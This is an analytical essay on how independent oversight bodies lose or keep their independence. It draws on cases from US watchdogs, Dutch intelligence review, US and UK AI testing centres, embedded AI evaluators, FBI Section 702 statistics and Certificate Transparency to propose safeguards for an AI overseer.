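| Access to records | Seeing how officials use their powers | Move the work to an office outside the watchdog's remit |
| Power to publish | Warning the legislature and the public | Order a pause, or classify the findings |
| Power to stop something | Ending a misuse | Change the law |

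In the American cases below, the controller targeted the watchdog's leaders first and its ability to publish soon after. Both steps are quick. A dismissal takes one email, while a budget cut usually has to go through the legislature. Dismissing the head also leaves the watchdog's files, staff and access in place. If the watchdog is an AI overseer, this may be worse than abolition, because all of its oversight capacity survives and nobody is left with the standing to object to a new use.

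### What the law adds in practice

An institution's formal independence is the protection from interference written in its rules, while its actual independence is how free it is from interference in practice. Researchers can read the formal protections in a statute, but actual independence is hard to observe because most interference happens in private.

Economists who study central banks developed the best-known measures of independence. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) scored central bank laws in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 provisions and combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1. Rules about the governor's appointment, term and dismissal made up a fifth of the index, and limits on lending to the government half.

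They also counted how often each country replaced its central bank governor. Above about 0.25 replacements a year, the average governor lasts less than four years, which is shorter than many electoral cycles, so governors probably depend on the government of the day. Argentina's rate was 0.93, or a new governor about every 13 months, while Iceland's was 0.03.

Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence did not predict inflation, but inflation was higher in those that replaced their central bank governors more often. This suggests that a statute protects a governor only where governments generally obey statutes.

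Turnover is an imperfect measure of a central bank's independence. A governor who does whatever ministers want may stay for decades, as Cukierman and colleagues recognised. High inflation can also cause turnover as well as result from it. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan (2008) studied governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation made a governor more likely to lose the job early. Cukierman and Webb had already tried a narrower measure in 1995, counting only governors who leave within six months of a political transition.

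However, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) later examined 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation, more strongly in the more democratic countries.

Research on regulators suggests something similar. In *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found that regulators with stronger formal independence had more independence in practice, but that the rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a change also mattered. Martino Maggetti (2007) had earlier compared 16 Western European regulators and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

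Strong protection may also affect whom politicians appoint. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2015) studied more than 700 top appointments to over 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed at agencies with greater formal independence. A government that cannot easily give orders to an agency has more reason to put an ally in charge of it. The founders of an AI overseer should therefore worry about appointments at least as much as dismissals.

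### The dismissals of January 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, with five members who serve staggered six-year terms and need Senate confirmation. No more than three may belong to the same party. The board can see agencies' records and publish reports, but it cannot stop a programme.

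It had some success without that power. In January 2014 the board reported that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records under section 215 of the PATRIOT Act lacked a sound legal basis, and Congress ended bulk collection the following year. (Edward Snowden's leaks had made the programme public by then, so the board can't take all the credit.)

In January 2025 the new administration told the board's three Democratic members to resign, then dismissed them when they refused. One seat was already vacant, so a single Republican remained. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer issue formal reports or open new inquiries as a board.

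Two of the three dismissed members sued. The statute gave them fixed terms but did not say that the president needed a reason to dismiss them. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the board's purpose implied such a requirement, since members whom the president could dismiss at will could hardly oversee the president's own agencies. An appeals court suspended the ruling that summer.

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they watch. Congress created the system in 1978 to uncover waste, fraud and abuse, and gave inspectors access to their agencies' records and the power to subpoena outsiders. The president can dismiss them, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons for each dismissal.

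On the night of 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, without notice, citing "changing priorities". Eight sued, and in September Judge Ana Reyes agreed that the president had broken the law. But she refused to reinstate them, because the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later. In October the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports all inspectors general, and the website where they publish their reports went offline for a time.

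The notice rule was meant to give Congress a month to object before an inspector left. The courts were unwilling to impose any consequence on a president who broke it, so it worked only as long as presidents chose to follow it.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court has since removed much of the legal basis for independent agencies in the United States. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to protect members of multi-member commissions from dismissal without cause. In March 2025 the president dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. On 29 June 2026 the Court sided with the president by six votes to three and overruled the precedent.

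The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court said that executive power includes writing rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them. The president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will.

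On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office while her case continued. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the majority placed the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the first two national banks, which the founding generation kept out of presidential control. Cook was also entitled to some explanation of the evidence against her, a way to respond and a deadline to do so. An AI regulator could hardly base a claim to independence on a historical tradition dating to 1791, as the Federal Reserve can.

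Under *Slaughter*, designers who give an American AI overseer more dangerous powers are likely to leave it with less protection from the president. An overseer that can license models, fine developers or order them to stop acts against private parties, so the president can probably dismiss its leaders at will. A body that only tests and reports has a better argument for protection, though the Court declined to define the limits of executive power.

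Congress can still require Senate approval for appointments, a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or a supermajority vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that on a commission balanced between the parties, a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the minority. But a president who can dismiss minority members may be able to leave their seats empty. These rules can also prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

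Whether that is a drawback depends on what the body does. If a president dismisses most of a commission that licenses AI models, a quorum rule keeps the remaining loyalists from using the licences against opponents. But the same rule silences a privacy board when the president dismisses most of its members, as happened in 2025. Congress could require a quorum for orders that restrict companies but let any remaining member of a watchdog see records and publish.

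Congress could also place the watchdog in the legislative branch. The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress, and its head serves for 15 years and can be removed only by Congress. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. An auditor of this kind could inspect an AI overseer and report on it, but could not give it orders.

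### A Dutch committee with binding powers

The Netherlands allows an unusually direct comparison between advisory and binding oversight. The Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) checks whether the two Dutch intelligence services obey the law. The head of the country's highest administrative court, the head of its supreme court and the national ombudsman recommend candidates for the committee. Parliament nominates members from that list, and the government appoints them.

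In 2020 the committee found that the services had unlawfully kept bulk datasets, which held information on large numbers of people of no interest to them. The law required the services to assess within 18 months which data were relevant and delete the rest. They had avoided the requirement by declaring entire datasets relevant. But the committee's oversight reports were advisory, and the ministers kept the data.

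Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, then filed a complaint about the same practice. The committee's decisions on complaints are binding, and in June 2022 it ordered the services to delete five datasets. The committee, the law and the practice were the same as before, so the outcome changed because the committee could issue an order.

The government also sought to change the law, and a temporary act came into force in July 2024. It relaxed some of the advance checks on investigations of foreign hackers and let the services keep bulk data for longer, with repeated approval. In return, it gave the CTIVD binding powers over these investigations while they are under way, with a right of appeal to the courts. Bert Hubert, a member of the separate commission that approves surveillance in advance, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plans. A controller can still weaken binding oversight,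 but in this case it took years and a public vote.

### The American AI testing centre

The US government's main AI testing centre has almost none of the protections in the table above. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. Leading AI companies gave it access to their models under voluntary agreements. The centre could not block a model's release or require a company to cooperate.

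NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group, chaired by the institute from November 2024, that brought in the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and others to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress did not have to vote on the change, because no statute defined the centre's role.

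#### Four days in April

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House had him removed four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designations in court. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

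Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July, after three months. An official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. Two directors had left within four months. Four months is too short for a meaningful average, but even Argentina's central bank took about two years to lose two governors.

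#### The June order and the halt to public reports

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It invites companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. It also orders the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides when to share these assessments with developers and researchers.

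A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, says the centre would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

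The reported reason was security, as officials increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed report on what a model can do might tell an attacker which model to use and which of its safeguards are weak. Anthropic itself had at first released Mythos only to selected organisations so that they could look for vulnerabilities.

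But the halt covered whole reports, while the danger lies in particular details. In a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) supported a larger role for the NSA but asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible. He cited CAISI's work warning businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Reports like this help defenders, and the government could have removed sensitive passages from others.

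The order also gave a central role to the NSA, which breaks into foreign computer networks and helps defend American ones. Early access to a model that is good at hacking would help with both tasks. This does not show that the NSA has used test access for attacks, but outsiders can no longer check what the government learned from a test or how it used the result.

#### An informal line to the White House

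CAISI had little say even when its subject dominated the news. In 2026 the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, in which the test results apparently made little difference.

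The administration later renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre still had no permanent head. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer published. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

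Critics feared that officials might now alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that a closer relationship with the president could bring it more attention and money. They may be right about the money, since Congress gives the centre only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But an informal arrangement is the worst way to get it, because a request to keep the White House informed may leave no record, whereas a formal transfer would leave a document that Congress could read and a court could examine.

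The public record contains no clear case of someone using CAISI's tests for an improper purpose, but it does show how quickly an administration could remove the obstacles to such misuse. Between April and June, the administration replaced the director, stopped the reports and gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies, all without new legislation.

Congress has considered a remedy, the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. After *Slaughter*, such a law might not protect the director from removal, but it could still require the centre to run certain tests, which would make the centre harder to sideline.

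### Britain and the European Union

Like CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, has no statute protecting it, and relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and narrowed its focus without needing a vote in Parliament.

In practice the British institute has done much better than CAISI. Transformer estimated in 2026 that it had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

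These links give the institute influence, but they would also make it easy to redirect. In practice, its independence depends largely on ministers valuing its work, and a future prime minister could end that as quickly as the White House did.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers and a firmer legal basis. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can restrict a model or fine its developer. Only new EU legislation can take these powers away. But the office is a department of the Commission, not a separate agency, so its staff answer to the same commissioners who negotiate trade deals and promote European industry.

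The Act is stricter with member states, whose supervisory authorities must act independently and without bias. It also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. An alert can start an investigation, but the panel cannot stop the Commission from misusing it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The president cannot dismiss a private evaluator, and that protection has become more valuable since *Slaughter*. But the evaluator usually works inside the company it examines, and the company controls it in most of the ways that matter, deciding whom to admit, what they see and how long they stay.

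#### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The following month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work on these terms. Anthropic said that evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

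METR had already tested the arrangement by having staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

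A right to redact can matter a great deal even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

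Anthropic's reason is plausible, and sharing research secrets with competitors could itself make AI more dangerous. But readers have to trust METR that the evidence supports the conclusion. Redactions were less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report said that, apart from a few noted exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

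METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company with a veto over the review might well have removed the statement about the threshold.

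Critics doubt that this amounts to independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges adds that accounting rules would probably bar people with such ties from auditing Anthropic.

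The comparison with bank supervisors fails because, as Gyges points out, a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave, whereas an AI company can ask its evaluator to leave. The comparison works better as a description of access. METR's findings on access are hard to dismiss, because a fully captured evaluator would not have announced that its host had redacted most of the best evidence.

Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor normally checks a precise claim against an agreed standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If that is right, an auditor's verdict depends heavily on personal judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence to correct it. Redactions therefore do more damage in a young field like this than in accounting.

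#### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than Altman promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models OpenAI uses only internally.

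That last restriction keeps the most important cases from the public. Developers often use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release, and an evaluator who found a serious problem in one could not publish it. The agreement does send the complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there too. Transluce can also say publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

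Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a longer assignment. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

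If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, Apollo could publish the claim only with supporting documents or OpenAI's agreement. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

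Goodfire is the least like an auditor. It will use its tools for studying the inside of AI models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. This work may well make the models safer, but a supplier is poorly placed to report on its customer.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The US government now wants every leading developer to have an outside auditor. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord commits the companies to four levels of checks, including outside evaluators and independent board-level supervision.

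In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each voluntarily pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The terms differ most on who pays, who can end the access and who can publish.

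| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | The accord leaves hiring to each company, which would normally pay |
| Who can end the access | Anthropic, according to Gyges | The pilot lasts six weeks; OpenAI decides on further access | Each company, since the pledge is voluntary |
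| Who can publish | METR, subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and only about released models | The published deadlines do not say |

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that who pays an auditor matters a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

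AI developers could also pay into a common pool, which would assign an auditor to each of them. That would reduce the companies' influence over their auditors, but whoever ran the pool would choose who inspects every leading AI laboratory. The obvious candidate to run it is what the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind the December deadlines. Its chair, Jay Clayton, oversees the country's spy agencies as Director of National Intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, that Clayton would also lead White House discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

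An intelligence chief has good reasons to care about AI security, and can protect secrets that an ordinary regulator might lose. But the agencies under Clayton would also gain from learning early what each model can do and where its defences are weak. Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic while negotiating a contract with the company.

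## Duties to publish how oversight is used

The main argument for making an overseer publish how it uses its powers is that a controller can easily dismiss a board, but cannot dismiss everyone who reads a public record. Transparency rules in AI law usually require disclosure by developers instead. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, which must publish an anonymised summary each year. The summary would show what had gone wrong at the companies, but not whether the office had passed an incident report to the police or to a rival developer.

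### What an overseer could publish

A law could require an AI overseer to publish six kinds of information about its own conduct. The examples below are invented.

| Information | Example | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Requests made | 40 demands for training records in three months | A rise that no safety problem explains |
| Purposes claimed | 30 for safety tests, 10 for tax enforcement | A task the founders never gave it |
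| Agencies served | Six files passed to an intelligence agency | A safety body working for someone else |
| Refusals | One ministry's request turned down | Pressure from above or, if there are never any refusals, a rubber stamp |
| Errors | An inspector opened the wrong company's file | Careless or improper use |
| Legal interpretations | "Serious risk" includes embarrassment to the government | A change in what the law permits without a vote |

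Refused requests are easy to leave out of oversight records because no search follows them. At the FBI, the deputy director must approve certain searches of intelligence data about American politicians and journalists. A 2025 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices*, recommended that the FBI record every such request, including those the deputy director refuses. The FBI declined, saying that this would take resources and add no privacy protection. The inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell whether the deputy director ever refuses a request.

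Publication can restrain people only if someone makes an accurate record and someone who can act on it reads it. The police who typed vague reasons into the Flock camera system left records that investigators read, but the entries were too inaccurate to show misuse.

### FBI searches for Americans

The best-documented test of a duty to publish concerns Section 702, which lets the US government collect foreigners' messages without a warrant and expires periodically unless renewed. FBI staff may search those messages for information about a particular American only if specific facts suggest that the search will find foreign intelligence.

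The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American spy agencies, publishes the number of these searches, most recently in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

| Year to the end of November | Searches for Americans | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | The attorney general authorises an internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | FBI systems leave out Section 702 data unless the user asks for it; lawyers must approve batches of 100 or more searches; staff must write out their reasons |
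| 2022 | 119,383 | The deputy director must approve searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Staff face penalties for repeated negligence; lawyers must approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A lawyer or supervisor must approve each search for an American, and the Justice Department must audit it |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI repairs a filter that had let staff search without leaving a record |

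Justice Department lawyers audit the searches and report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the programme in closed proceedings. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches. In 2018 the court held that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

The violations continued. FBI staff improperly searched for information about people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* puts the total at more than 278,000 between 2020 and early 2022. The public learned of this in 2023, when the government released court opinions.

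Some staff didn't know they were searching Section 702 data, because the FBI's systems included it automatically. Others used a tool that ran thousands of searches for a single stated reason, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

#### What made the number fall

The largest drop came in late 2021, after the FBI made changes to its systems in June and August that the court and the Justice Department's leaders had demanded. Publishing the counts cannot have caused this drop, because ODNI first published FBI counts in spring 2022, and the law did not require their publication until April 2024. Publicity may have helped indirectly, since the government had released the court's 2018 criticism in October 2019.

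A change in counting explains little of the drop. In its report for 2022, ODNI began to leave out duplicate FBI searches. The figures as first published, which *FBI Section 702 query violations* also records, fell 94%, from 3.4 million for 2021 to about 204,000 for 2022. Without duplicates, the fall was 96%. But 2021 was unusual because one investigation into foreign hackers accounted for most of the increase over 2020. From 2020 to 2022, the fall was 86%.

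The threat of non-renewal is a more likely explanation for the next drop. Section 702 was due to expire in December 2023, and that June the FBI introduced penalties for staff who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence. The 2023 releases also gave critics in Congress examples to use. The 2024 renewal wrote several of the FBI's own rules into law and required every search for information about an American to be approved and audited. The published count of these searches then fell by another 90%.

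Nobody has properly analysed the causes. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that staff were deterred from searching by paperwork, repeated audits and the fear of "FISA jail", though none of those who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so. Judging by the dates alone, the software change and the approval rule for batches probably caused most of the change. Publicity later helped turn rules that the FBI could have dropped on its own into rules that only Congress can repeal.

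Several officials worried that the FBI was now missing real threats. A count alone makes every search look like an intrusion, and an AI inspector who expects bad headlines may likewise request too little information. More detailed figures help, and ODNI now reports how many search terms the FBI used mainly to protect the person searched for (786 in the latest year) and how many related to someone under investigation (3,934).

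#### Searches that left no record

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main system that let a user pick someone who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read their messages. The system did not classify this as a search, so it required no reason or approval and kept no record. The lawyers, who have no access to the system, find such functions by watching FBI staff at work.

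They thought most of these searches would have met the legal standard because each one narrowed an earlier search, but they had no data to check this. The FBI turned off the filter in early 2025 and later restored it with the usual prompts and records.

The government's fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives 5,518 as the total number of searches for 2024, but that figure omits an unknown number of them. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a legal advocacy group, concludes that the real number is probably unknowable. It also points out that nobody audited the missing searches, which weakens the evidence that compliance had improved.

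#### A ruling the government kept back

The court described the filter in an opinion of 18 March 2025. The government has 180 days to release significant opinions, and it published this one after 178.

A year later it missed the deadline. On 17 March 2026 the court approved another year of surveillance but objected to other filtering tools. The public knows about this only because the *New York Times* reported it in April (The American Prospect, 2026). According to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, the NSA and the CIA use similar tools. If they do, the 2025 counts are incomplete too.

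In May the Trump administration missed a 15-day deadline, set by the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, to declassify a FISA Court opinion, according to Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026). *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the legal deadline passed in September. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion on 24 November.

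Congress needs the opinion now because legislators are debating whether to restore Section 702 but cannot publicly discuss the ruling that keeps the programme running. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection continues under the court's March approval.

Freedom-of-information requests are a poor substitute for a duty to publish. The Cato Institute (2026) requested records of FBI violations and was told to expect the first 128 pages in August, two months after the vote they might have informed.

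A publication deadline without a penalty relies on the goodwill of the body that wants to keep the secret. An AI law could bar an overseer from relying on any legal interpretation that is still unpublished after 180 days, unless a judge grants more time. Officials who wanted to keep using a power based on that interpretation would then have a reason to publish it.

### The secret meaning of "relevance"

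An accurate count can also hide a practice if readers don't know how much each item covers. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the government ask the same court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the government persuaded the court that this covered Americans' phone records in bulk. It argued that analysts could not know in advance which calls would lead to an unknown plotter, so they needed to have the whole collection available to search.

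The court renewed its approval about every 90 days, but no judge wrote a full opinion explaining this reading until August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks. Throughout those years the Justice Department reported publicly to Congress on its use of the law. For 2012 it counted 212 applications for business records. Readers could not tell from this number that a few of the resulting orders each covered the calls of millions of people.

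Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall knew how the government had interpreted the law. They warned in 2011 that Americans would be shocked to learn of the interpretation, but secrecy rules kept them from disclosing it.

The information the court received was unreliable too. In 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking new phone records each day against a list of almost 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the court's standard.

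In 2015, a federal appeals court rejected the government's reading of "relevant" because under that reading the word limited almost nothing. That year Congress also required the government to publish significant opinions of the surveillance court, but a 2019 ruling weakened this requirement, as Mackey (2019) explains in *Court Denies EFF Effort to Obtain Classified Significant Surveillance Court Opinions*.

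A body that oversees AI and has the power to demand information "relevant to serious risk" could decide that the phrase covers every conversation users have had with a chatbot. It could then demand them all in one letter and truthfully report a single request. To prevent this, the law should require the overseer to publish how it interprets the statute, how many requests it makes, and how many people's data it receives.

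### A public log for website certificates

In each of these cases, outsiders depended on the agency to count its own actions. Website security has a better arrangement, called Certificate Transparency, in which browsers usually reject a website's certificate unless it has been recorded in a public log.

A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real website of, say, a bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and any authority that browsers trust can issue one for almost any site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created more than 500 false certificates. Someone used a false Google certificate to spy on users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Google had no way of seeing that the certificate existed.

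Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper published a remedy in 2013. It works as follows.

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final copy to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate. Chrome has rejected new certificates without them since 2018.
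4. The log adds the entry to a hash tree, a structure that exposes any later change, and signs the result.
5. Monitors read the new entries. A site's owner, or a service the owner hires, looks for certificates that the owner never ordered.

#### How the hash tree works

A hash function H turns any file into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. Suppose a log has four entries with fingerprints h1, h2, h3 and h4. The log combines them in pairs and then combines the results:

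- h12 = H(h1, h2)
- h34 = H(h3, h4)
- R4 = H(h12, h34)

R4 is the root, a single fingerprint of the whole log, and the log signs it.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the third entry, the log supplies h4 and h12. The checker computes h3 from the entry itself, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof needs two fingerprints for a log of four entries and about 30 for a log of a billion.

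A consistency proof shows that the log's operator has only added entries. Suppose the operator adds two entries to a log of four, whose root was R4, and the new entries have the combined fingerprint h56. The new root is R6 = H(R4, h56). Anyone who kept R4 needs only h56 to confirm that the new log begins with the same four entries. If the operator had deleted or altered the second entry, the calculation would not produce the new log's root.

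#### What the logs exposed

In September 2015 Google found from public certificate logs that Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued certificates for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec called them internal tests and at first admitted to 23 test certificates. Google soon found more in the logs, and Symantec eventually listed 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. After researchers found further violations in 2017, Google and other browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

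Here the certificate authority could not easily avoid making a record, Google had a strong reason to read it, and browser makers could put an authority out of business.

The same system later failed because nobody was checking the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare. Anyone could have seen them in the logs, but Cloudflare, which offers its own monitoring service, learned of them only when outsiders raised the alarm in September 2025.

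Certificate Transparency does not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and an attacker can use one until somebody notices. Software that doesn't require log timestamps will accept an unlogged certificate. A dishonest log operator could also show one version of the log to a victim and another to everyone else, so observers have to compare the signed roots they receive.

### A request log for an AI overseer

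An AI overseer could similarly log its demands for data, such as a request for a developer's training records, while keeping the contents of those demands secret. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues proposed a related system for American surveillance orders in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018).

1. The inspector writes a full record of the request, naming the company, the data, the purpose, the legal basis, the official who approved it and any other agency that will receive the data.
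2. The overseer's system adds a long random number to the record and computes the fingerprint of both together. Without the random number, an outsider could try every likely combination of company and purpose until one matched.
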